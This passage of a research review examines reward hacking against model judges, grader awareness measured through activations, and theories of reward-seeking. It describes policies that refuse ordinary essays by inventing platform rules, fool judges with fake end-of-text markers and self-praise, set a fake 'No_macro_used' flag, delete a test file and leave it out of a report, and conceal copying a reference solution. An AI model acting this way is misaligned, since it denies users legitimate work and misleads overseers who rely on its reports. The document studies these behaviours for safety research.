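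A judge's bias can grow during training. If a judge gives higher scores for headings, for example, its bonus increases as the policy writes more of them. Yang and colleagues argue that a merely biased judge would shift its curve by a constant, so curves moving in opposite directions must indicate reward hacking, but this holds only if the judge inflates every score equally. The curves show that the two judges increasingly disagree about this policy's answers, and deciding which judge is right requires separate evidence. The answers support Claude's scores, because late in training they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer in the science run hit the length limit.

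In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the rubric items that the training judge newly marked as satisfied at each checkpoint. They measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

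So a better judge leaves less to exploit. But both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit for a two-part item when the answer contained only one part, read in claims the answer never made, or accepted something that was only roughly on topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, in nearly the same proportions. This makes the distinction between $u_k$ and $s$ less clear. If the strong judge has the weak judge's faults in a milder form, some of what a policy learns from the weak judge should occasionally work on the strong one.

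An answer key makes it possible to measure accuracy without relying on a judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, with judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. When the smaller policy trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters, its acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Against the smallest judge it faced, with 1 billion parameters, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. None of the twelve pairings of policy and judge improved average accuracy by more than 4 points. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the larger policy gained about 5 points, but the smaller one made no clear gain from either kind of reward. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent. In one, every step was right until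 the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Other judges would probably miss an error like that too.

### Tricks that work on judges in general

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reason before they score. The judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and policies trained against them also scored well when gpt-oss-120b graded them. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The scores alone would suggest that judges that reason more produce better policies.

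When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note that the response had correctly refused, and a made-up rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. gpt-oss-120b gave this answer a 9. The researchers checked over 100 answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout. The strategy still worked after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it.

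The refusing policy also succeeded on Arena-Hard, an outside benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. It won 89.6% of the creative writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% of those on a set of hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares answers in pairs, won 90.8% and 86.2% respectively, about level with o3. It relied on fake end-of-text markers, made-up extra requirements that its answer met, and a lot of self-praise.

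Fooling gpt-oss-120b is limited evidence that a policy can fool judges in general, because the training judge had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out the copying and trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, policies trained against them no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judges with and without copying agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on ordinary answers (85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement). Two judges can therefore agree on normal text but fall for different tricks. The Arena-Hard result is better evidence of shared bias because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, although it and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

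Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller version of the swap in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy to write a *preamble*, a set of instructions placed before the question, for a separate model that answered the question and was not trained. The policy's reward was the score from 1 to 10 that Command R+, a model made by Cohere, gave the resulting answer. After training, they showed a small Cohere model's answers, with and without preambles, to several judges not used in training and to human raters who did not know which answers used a preamble.

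| Scored by | Without preamble | With preamble | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command R+ (training judge) | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 0.31 |
| Human raters | 6.22 | 6.24 | 0.02 |

The judges use the scale differently, so the gains are only roughly comparable. If they are compared directly, half to three quarters of the preambles' gain with Command R+ came from bias that other judges share, and almost none came from quality. Scores rose most on reasoning and mathematics, where the judge was given the correct answers. Across all the models tested, accuracy on those questions was 45.9% without preambles and 44.2% with them. The researchers suspect that layout raised the scores, because the preambles led to tidy paragraphs under explanatory headers. On Arena-Hard, the preambles added 3.5 points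 when Command R+ judged and 1.2 when GPT-4 did.

Wang and colleagues provide a further example, in which they planted biases in training. One policy, trained on instruction-following with a bonus for praising its own answer, scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, 10.5 to 8.5, so an outside judge would have picked the policy that had learned to praise itself.

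### One run in sixteen

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, reports an exploit found by accident while training four open models on four mixtures of rewards, 16 runs in all, for a project on getting models to admit when a question has no answer. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on trivia questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. The policy's score on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, changed little for 400 steps, then rose from about 5% to about 95%. On a fixed sample at the end of training, which Su considers the cleaner measurement, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

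The policy had started writing headers, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context", which it often made up. GPT-4o's grades were consistent, with five repeat gradings agreeing to within about a point. To test whether the format was raising scores, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to other policies' answers without changing what they said. Their scores rose by 7 to 13 points, though GPT-4o may have let some correct information slip in when it knew the right answer, which would account for part of the rise. The policy had learned to exploit a bias that was available to every policy graded by this judge.

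Su then replaced the judge's long prompt, full of worked examples and rules for edge cases, with a five-line question about whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su trained new policies under this prompt, and the exploit never came back. This doesn't show that the exploit worked only on the original judge. Su did not give the old policy's answers to the judge with the new prompt, so nobody knows whether the headers would have fooled it.

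The absence of the exploit is also limited evidence that the simpler prompt is harder to fool, though it may well be. Twelve of the original runs used the trivia judge, and one of them learned the exploit. If every run had a 1 in 12 chance of learning it, there would be about a 35% chance that none of another twelve runs did, and that chance would fall below 5% only after about 35 runs. Su mentions "many more" runs without giving a number. The case mostly shows that whether a policy finds a bias depends a lot on luck.

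### Better answers, by the rubric's standard

Some of what policies learn from judges is real improvement. In Yang's medical run, both judges' scores improved for the first 240 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues scored their medical policies on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, and the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving there when training ended. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports training with three different judges while keeping the questions, rubrics and starting policy the same. A separate evaluation judge scored all the resulting policies much higher than the starting one and about the same as each other. If the policies had mainly learned their own judges' quirks, their scores should have differed more. The policy trained with the Claude judge did pick up one quirk, as that judge rewarded longer answers and the policy ran into the length limit more often.

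But all these comparisons rely on rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a strong judge doesn't fully make up for what a rubric leaves out. They had the three-model panel compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

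This is probably because about 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could be bloated or subtly false. A policy can therefore raise its rubric score by adding material, and every judge that applies the rubric faithfully will give it the higher score. In the notation above, the rubric's bias is part of $s$ as long as the judges share the rubric.

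### What carries over to new questions

A policy that has learned to model its judge should be able to use that model on new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to test what carries over to such questions. Their policies, built on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

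On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The policy had memorized which wrong answers its judge accepted on individual questions, but had not learned why the judge accepted them. Training against a grader that accepted wrong answers at random had much the same effect. These were small models trained for only 120 steps, but if they had learned a detailed model of the judge, it should have shown up in this comparison.

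Doubts about a whole category did carry over from the judges to the policies. Several judges were unsure about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. Yue and Vance made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. On questions absent from training, Llama policies trained against these judges refused to name 89% to 98% of the former capitals they had known, but still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policies correctly named 95% of the capitals they had refused to give, which shows that the knowledge was intact.

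A handful of examples was enough to cause this. The 750 training questions included twelve former capitals that the policy got right, and Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those twelve by hand. When they rejected none, Llama refused 31% of the former capitals it knew. When they rejected four, it refused 85%, and when they rejected all twelve, it refused 97%. Using a different judge would not have exposed the problem. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too, and a majority vote of five judges did the same damage.

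The policies also exaggerated differences in their judges' rejection rates. One judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The payoffs explain this sharper split. Since "I don't know" earns 0.5, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above one half. That chance was 16% for former states and 54% for present-day ones, so a policy that can tell only which category a question belongs to earns the most by always refusing questions about former states and always answering those about present-day ones. This could be called a model of the judge, but it would distinguish only between the two categories.

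### A policy that was told what graders like

In 2025 Anthropic built a model that exploits its graders, for an "auditing game" in which teams of researchers tried to discover what was wrong with it. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about 52 fictional systematic errors that reward models supposedly make. *Diff Mining* (2026), which tests a method for detecting what a round of training has changed in a model, describes two of them. In one, reward models give recipes higher ratings if they include chocolate, however unsuitable, and in the other they penalize a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and afterward it exploited the other 5 as well.

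The 5 held-out errors are important because the model was never rewarded for acting on them, so a habit formed by reward can't explain why it did. One of them was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a color. To act on this, the model had to combine something it had read about graders with a general tendency, learned from the other 47 errors, to do what graders reward. That is grader-modeling by any reasonable definition, and it generalized beyond the cases the model was rewarded for.

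The model may use more color words in Spanish simply because it has read many documents that mention Spanish and colors together. *Diff Mining* found color words among the words that training had made more likely in Spanish text, which fits either explanation. Comparing the model with a copy that read the documents but never learned to exploit anything would help distinguish the two.

Even on the stronger reading, the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training against a judge. It shows that a language model can learn to use beliefs about its graders, but the researchers supplied those beliefs. A policy trained against a real judge gets only scores, and would have to infer the judge's preferences from those or from its earlier training data. Anthropic also made knowledge of the grader unusually useful by including dozens of unrelated errors, each applying to a different kind of request,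 whereas a real judge may have only a few preferences that apply everywhere. Finally, the errors concerned reward models because Anthropic wrote them that way, and documents about the quirks of test suites might have worked just as well.

### What a fixed habit explains equally well

Habit is enough to explain Su's headers and the placeholder lists in Yang's late answers, since the policy produced them whatever the question was. Liu's refusing policy makes up a new rule for each request, but it does so by inserting the user's own words into a fixed template. A policy can do that without modeling why it works on the judge.

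Alazraki and colleagues come close to measuring how much tailoring contributed. In one variation, the preamble writer was not given the question, so it could not adapt its instructions to the topic. Its preambles still raised Command R+'s score by 0.47 points, compared with 0.64 when the writer had the question. With two larger answering models, preambles written without the question kept more than 80% of the gain. Adapting to the question therefore added up to about a quarter of the gain, and that part may have come from adapting to the subject rather than to the judge. Some of the successful preambles were also repetitive and barely readable, which one would not expect from a writer reasoning about its reader.

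In one of Mahmoud's measurements, the researchers had the policy write answers with a rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The two likelihoods converged over training, so the policy increasingly wrote without the rubric as if it could see it. This could mean that the policy had learned to anticipate rubrics, but it could also mean that it had learned to make every answer longer and more complete, since nearly all the rubrics reward inclusion. With the weak judge, the convergence stalled or reversed partway through training while the judge's score kept rising, so the later gains can't have come from better guesses about the rubric.

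A habit can explain Yue and Vance's result if the habit depends on the category of the question. It would still count as a habit if the policy kept to it after being told that the judge now grades answers about Yugoslavia differently, but none of these experiments told a policy that its judge had changed. The auditing game is the only result here that a habit can't fully explain, because a habit accounts for the 47 errors the model practiced but not the 5 it didn't.

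## Whether judged environments raise grader awareness

Researchers working with small open models have inferred what a policy learned from its answers alone. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports reading a much larger model's activations during training. It compared coding environments (sets of practice tasks with their tools and grader) where the model was likely to exploit a model judge with ones where it was less likely to. This is probably the closest anyone has come to directly comparing judged rewards with other rewards. Anthropic found more grader awareness in the environments where exploitation was more likely. Almost none of it showed up in the model's writing, so the finding depends on how reliable the methods for reading activations are.

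### Turning activations into text

The main method was a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two language models. The verbalizer, $V$, receives the activation $h$ from a single point in a text and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor, $R$, sees only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both to minimize the average squared error

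$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

A description that omits something important about the activation leads to a worse reconstruction, so training favors informative descriptions. The NLAs in the paper captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

The formula doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep them readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries, but false details still appear. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby points is more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text the model was reading, but not claims about how the model interpreted it.

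The researchers did find indirect support. NLA descriptions mentioned evaluation more often when Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a test than when it was doing real work, and tended to mention it less after the researchers made the tests more realistic. In a further experiment, they gave Opus 4.6 the familiar request for an odd number alongside a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activation at that point made the model much more likely to give an odd number. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the choice, though the behavior was fragile and did not appear when the researchers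 used Anthropic's public interface.

Anthropic checked its NLA results with a simpler tool, the *contrastive probe*. The researchers computed a direction $v$ as in the Qwen steering experiment, here from the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and a version that mentions grading. The probe's reading for an activation $h$ is

$$\cos(h - \bar{h},\; v)$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the activations they collected. They used five versions of the second prompt. The mildest mentioned only a training episode, others mentioned grading on correctness or on style, and the most specific described a style that explicitly exploits a model judge. A probe can't make up details as an NLA can, but it will respond to anything that happens to lie in the same direction, including a general resemblance to training.

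### High-risk and low-risk environments

Anthropic sorted its coding environments by the risk of "grader hacking", which it defines as exploiting model-based graders for higher reward. It considered, among other things, the kinds of prompt in each environment and what the environment was meant to teach. The high-risk environments rewarded behavior that models graded.

The researchers randomly picked 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model had written in each episode, or attempt at a task. They ran the NLA on each token and checked the descriptions for references to grading. A Claude model then used this evidence to classify whether the episode showed unspoken grader awareness and, if so, whether that awareness was nominal or exploitative.

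If a share $f$ of the tokens in an episode show grader awareness, the chance that at least one of 50 independent samples shows it is $1 - (1-f)^{50}$.

| Share of tokens showing awareness | Chance that a sample of 50 includes one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The sampling will usually miss a model that considers its grader only once, at a decisive moment in a long episode. With the same sampling, an NLA that wrongly mentions grading at one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of episodes on the first pass, before Claude's review. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this sampling to detect suspicion of being evaluated, and they warn that such rates are useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how often a model really believes it is being evaluated.

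Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost exclusively there. In most cases the model seemed only to register that a grader existed. The probe readings agreed with the NLA. They were higher in the high-risk set than in the low-risk set, and within the high-risk set they were higher for episodes the NLA had marked as aware. The agreement within the high-risk set is better evidence that the NLA was detecting something real, because differences between the two sets can't explain it. Anthropic couldn't measure grader awareness with a third method, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a learned dictionary of features. It suspects that the dictionary lacked the right features or that its procedure for interpreting them was inadequate.

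A related review of Mythos 5's transcripts suggests what such awareness can look like. A coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's version history, which it hadn't been forbidden to read. It followed the solution and justified one choice by saying that it matched the reference and was "a reasonably concise name". There, the NLA described reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice" and not just "matching the grader". The agent's final report didn't mention that it had seen the solution.

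### What differed besides the grader

Nobody assigned tasks to graders at random, so the two sets of environments may differ in many ways that affect awareness. The prompts differ, and some may look more like exams. The objectives also differ, and an environment that rewards good communication gives a model more reason to think about a reader than one that rewards working code, however the work is graded.

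The low-risk set may also contain judges. Anthropic does not say how that set is scored. In some charts it labels the two sets "behavioral" and "non-behavioral", which suggests that programs do much of the scoring in the low-risk set, but an environment with a well-designed judge could also count as low-risk. And because Anthropic sorted the environments by how exploitable their judges seemed, it picked out those where modeling the judge was likely to be useful. The finding might therefore be that *exploitable* judges raise awareness. It would then not show what an average judge does, or how an exploitable judge compares with an equally exploitable test suite.

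The measure may also be biased toward finding exploitative awareness in environments with judges. Awareness counts as exploitative if the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions, but a test suite doesn't interpret anything. If a coding agent guesses that a hidden test covers the year 2100 and writes its patch to pass that test, it is modeling its grader, yet a reviewer could reasonably call this awareness nominal. Claude also had a summary of the training environment when it reviewed each episode, and it may have been more likely to see exploitation if the summary mentioned a judge that rewards a certain style. Neither problem affects the probes, but the probes don't distinguish nominal awareness from exploitative awareness.

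### The rise during training

Anthropic repeated the measurement on copies of the model saved at different points in training. In the high-risk environments, both nominal and exploitative awareness increased over training, and nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that searches only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that the task doesn't contain also flagged more episodes over training, though far fewer than the NLA did. In the low-risk environments there was little increase.

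This is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single moment. Let $H$ be the rate of awareness in the high-risk environments and $L$ the rate in the low-risk ones. The quantity of interest is how much more $H$ grew:

$$(H_{\text{late}} - H_{\text{early}}) - (L_{\text{late}} - L_{\text{early}})$$

If exam-like prompts add ten percentage points to $H$ throughout training, those points cancel out when we measure the change in the gap, so a constant difference like this can't explain why the gap widened.

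The subtraction does not rule out other explanations. Training could have made the model more sensitive to exam-like prompts, which would widen the gap even if the type of grader made no difference. Episodes in the high-risk set could also have grown longer, and Anthropic's later work on Mythos 5.1 found that long episodes contain much more reasoning about graders. The result also may not fully carry over to the released model, because Anthropic did this analysis on a different version of Mythos 5 and is not confident that the final version's training followed the same course.

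### Suppressing the awareness

To test whether the awareness affected behavior, the researchers built three directions, much as they had for the probes, from prompts in which the Assistant will be graded, is exploiting its judge, or is using a style that explicitly exploits a judge. While the model worked on tasks from the high-risk environments, they pushed its activations away from one of these directions at every layer, weakly enough that the quality of its output barely changed. For comparison, they also built a meaningless direction from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

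The researchers counted three habits in the text the model addressed to users: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls (as in the bug-fixing example), "virtue signaling" about its own conduct, and announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. All three became less common. The model's reward for graded behavior also fell, and the most specific direction lowered it most. The researchers noticed little change in the content of the solutions or how the model implemented them, though they didn't measure this.

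The drop in reward is the most important of these results for the selection argument. Weakening the model's representation of being graded lowered its score, as we would expect if that representation had helped the model earn reward. The result is also evidence that the three habits are not completely fixed, since they depended partly on something inside the model that varies with the situation.

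But the representation could have earned reward without any reasoning about the judge. Training may have taught the model to announce its obedience whenever a task seems to be graded. Weakening the representation would then weaken this habit and lower the reward, even if the model had not learned why the judge rewards these announcements. Ruling this out would require giving models opposite beliefs about the judge, as in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

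The most specific direction comes from a sentence about a *style* that exploits a judge, so moving away from it may have removed showy writing directly, without affecting any belief about grading. That could be why it lowered the reward most. This objection applies less to the direction from the sentence that mentions only grading.

Anthropic ran the steering experiment only in high-risk environments. Running it in low-risk ones would have shown whether a sense of being graded increases reward there too. If it did, the case that judges have a special effect would be much weaker.

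### Making the prompts look like real use

Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its staff using the model for coding. The awareness must therefore depend on something about the training environments, but real work differs from training in so many ways that this comparison alone doesn't identify which difference is responsible.

In a more controlled test, the researchers made training prompts more realistic by rewriting the user's message and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds the model in real use. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, much as they had with steering, but awareness, as measured by the NLA, decreased only modestly.

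Suppose, as an invented example, that removing all the awareness cuts the share of reports with judgment calls from 40% to 20%, and that the effect is proportional. An edit that removes a fifth of the awareness should then cut the share to about 36%. If the share falls to 25% instead, something else about the prompt must account for 11 of the 15 points. Anthropic likewise concludes from its real results that features of the training prompts other than grader awareness also influence the habits.

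A judge still scored the answers to the edited prompts, and the fall in reward suggests that it still rewarded the habits. The model seems to have remained nearly as aware of being graded as before, but it did less of what earned reward. A policy that was working out what its judge rewarded should have kept doing it. Habits tied to the prompt's appearance explain this better. However, the NLA may have missed part of the fall in awareness, since it samples few tokens and detects a passing thought about grading as readily as one that shapes the answer.

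Anthropic does not consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment, but it does have a practical worry. If a model behaves in the rewarded way only when it detects a grader, a model trained to communicate well may do so in training but not in use. In this case the loss would be small, because Anthropic doubts that the three habits are desirable.

### Judges, habits or missing criteria

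Three findings support the view that training against model judges rewards modeling the grader: awareness was more common where rewards depended on model-graded behavior, it grew mainly there, and suppressing it lowered the reward. No other study has all three findings for a model of this size. However, the study lacks a comparison group of environments that differ only in having a program as the grader.

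The evidence also fits fairly well with the view that judges instill habits. Most of the awareness was passive, and the behavior that depended on it consisted of a few stock phrases and gestures, which went away when the prompts looked different. If the model had been tailoring its work to each rubric, suppressing its awareness should have changed more than these phrases and gestures. However, the researchers counted only three behaviors, which they had already noticed were frequent, so they would have missed tailoring that differed from task to task.

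The withheld-criterion hypothesis offers a different reading of the two sets. It holds that the type of grader matters less than how much of the grading standard the request leaves out. People who ask an agent to fix a bug rarely say how they want it to describe its decisions, so an environment that rewards qualities like this will usually apply criteria missing from the request. When an environment rewards working code, the request may include most of the criteria. The hypothesis fits well with what the written-reasoning monitor caught: the model referred to guidelines that did not exist, as a model might if it were filling in a missing standard. Anthropic could test the idea by splitting each set according to whether the prompt states the grading criteria.

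### Other Claude models

Anthropic's earlier model Claude Mythos Preview provides evidence that unspoken reasoning about graders doesn't require a model judge. Anthropic described such reasoning as rare in that model's training and gave two examples, both of which seem to involve automated checks.

In one example, the task was to be done without macros. The model used macros anyway and set an unused variable, "No_macro_used", to true at the top of its script. The verbalizer's output described this as a signal to "potential checkers" and included guesses about which file restrictions the grader would check. Neither the description nor the guesses appeared in the model's own text.

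The other task was to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke a different test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, including a worry about being penalized for deleting tests. But the instructions had said that most of the reward came from passing tests, so the model had reason to think about grading. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did in either example. For Claude Opus 4.8, another earlier model, Anthropic reported grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes.

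Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 instead measures *written* reasoning about a grader, whether a program or a model. A Claude model looked for this reasoning in whole training transcripts, ignoring cases where the prompt had already mentioned grading. At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the long episodes in agentic coding environments contained such reasoning, and the rate stayed roughly constant throughout training. On matched tasks from 16 coding environments, Claude Opus 5 wrote about graders at a similar rate.

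This is consistent with the rise that Anthropic saw in Mythos 5, since unspoken awareness could grow while written awareness stays the same. It also suggests that much of the written reasoning about graders comes from before this stage of training, perhaps from text about how developers train models or from examples that earlier models wrote. If 60% of episodes contain reasoning about a grader, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the selection formula is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, so even a small advantage in reward should have made the rate climb. Since the rate stayed flat, either the episodes with such reasoning received about as much reward as the others, or something else in training held the rate down.

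In environments meant to teach alignment, or to make the model helpful, honest and harmless, only about 5% of episodes contained written reasoning about a grader at the end of training. These environments presumably rely heavily on model judges, because a program can't check most answers for honesty or harm. If judges were the main cause of such reasoning, it should be common there. Instead, it was concentrated in long coding episodes, much as OpenAI found that o3 metagamed often when fixing bugs and rarely when answering open questions about research. However, this comparison covers only what the model wrote, and almost all of Mythos 5's awareness of graders was unwritten.

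Frequent reasoning about graders also does not imply frequent cheating. In a large family of agentic coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, less often than any earlier Claude model Anthropic tested.

NLA readings also showed signs of grader awareness outside coding. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, an early version of Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well, declining to make the user's major decisions and recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, but at one point the NLA reading described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". This was a test scenario, not a training environment, so the model may have learned to expect grading during training and carried that expectation over, or it may have noticed that the conversation was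 artificial.

Anthropic published a related score for Mythos 5.2, released in November. It measures evaluation awareness, which covers any suspicion of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that readings of the model's activations linked such a suspicion to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

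*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a prompt line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line added, Fable 5.2 went from taking the shortcut in 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1 only went from 57% to 53%. The newer model evidently adjusted to what it learned about the evaluation. But the line revealed both that the model was being tested and that the test concerned its behavior, so the model may have been responding to either.

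## Whether a model of the grader becomes pursuit of reward

If a model changes its behavior after learning about a test, it has used that knowledge, but the change doesn't show what its goal was. The coding agent from the bug-fix example might know that its judge prefers full-page reports and still write the two lines its user asked for. If it writes the full page, it might value the judge's approval for its own sake, or it might want a high score only so that developers don't change its other goals.

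Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and Alex Mallen have each written about how training could lead a policy from knowing what earns reward to wanting reward. A model judge might seem to make that easier, because it reads the work and has preferences, so a policy can represent it as someone to please. That is hard to do with a test suite. None of the three relies on this difference, but their arguments have implications for it.

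### Reward as a cause and not a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Turner does not expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default. Suppose someone presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press triggers an update. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations and doesn't add a desire for button presses. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it, because thoughts about the button never led to reward before.

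Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors wanting to reach red things as much as wanting reward.

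The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern disagrees, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. More important here, Turner admitted in 2022 that he had not analyzed the case of a language model, which, unlike the robot, has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He has since accepted that such a model may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

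By Turner's argument, training against a judge probably strengthens thoughts about what readers approve of, because writing a report involves thinking about its reader. Training against hidden tests probably strengthens thoughts about inputs and edge cases instead. But after training, the reader is the user, so a policy that has learned to please readers may flatter users. If it does so even when it believes a grader would disapprove, it isn't seeking reward.

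The other implication is that a grader's errors separate reward from right answers. If a verifier gives reward exactly when the answer is right, training can't distinguish wanting reward from wanting right answers. A biased judge sometimes scores the worse answer higher, so only the judge's approval reliably accompanies reward. A reply to Turner makes this point about rewards in general, arguing that completing the task and getting the reward will differ unless developers take extraordinary care with the reward. A program can produce the same separation, as when the test rejected correctly read dates because of their format. On this argument, what matters is how often the grader is wrong, not whether it is a model or a program.

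### Reward within the episode

Carlsmith, a philosopher, described the *reward-on-the-episode seeker* in a 2023 report on scheming. Such a model values some part of the reward process for its own sake, but only within the episode, which for the coding agent runs from the user's request to the final report. A schemer also tries to score well in training, but does so to gain power or protect its goals later. In principle, a large enough reward within the episode could get the reward-seeker to reveal its motives, while a schemer would still have a reason to hide its own.

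Carlsmith defines this category by a time horizon and leaves open which part of the reward process the model values, so it includes models that value passing tests as well as models that value a judge's approval. The difference could still affect behavior, because a model that values approval has a reason to persuade the judge, while one that values passing has a reason to find out what the tests contain. Byrnes's tricksters and literal genies would then differ in motive as well as in method. But both would count as reward-seekers, and Carlsmith's definition gives no reason to expect more of them from training with judges than from training with tests.

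### Which motives training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the observation that people justify rival predictions about what AI systems will want in the same way, by arguing that each motive would produce behavior that training rewards. In this account, being selected means having influence over what the AI does in deployment. Mallen calls a model a *fitness-seeker* if it pursues that influence directly or pursues something that leads to it, such as reward. A schemer values being selected only as a means to a further goal, such as long-term power. A patchwork of context-specific drives can score as well as either.

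If all of these behave identically in training, the scores can't determine which one emerges. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, also by Mallen, gives one reason why reward-seeking might emerge. It is a simple goal, and a model that has it needs no extra reasoning to conclude that it should score well. Mallen adds that the same is true of several related goals. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, he concedes that the account leaves out something important, namely how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

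Mallen's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Suppose each part is worth up to 5 points. A policy that pursues only the reward model's score might earn all 5 of those points but only 2 from the tests, for a total of 7. A policy that pursues the total could earn 10, and so could one with a separate drive for each grader. Training on mixed rewards therefore favors either a general pursuit of reward or a collection of narrower drives over a motive aimed only at the judge.

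The idea that a judge gives the model someone to please may be more plausible when we consider the text a model was trained on. Fiction and memoirs portray many people who crave a teacher's or an employer's approval, and a policy could draw on such characters when it recognizes a judge. But the same books also portray many students who care only about passing the exam. Nobody has shown that either kind of character affects what reinforcement learning produces.

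### Two copies with opposite beliefs

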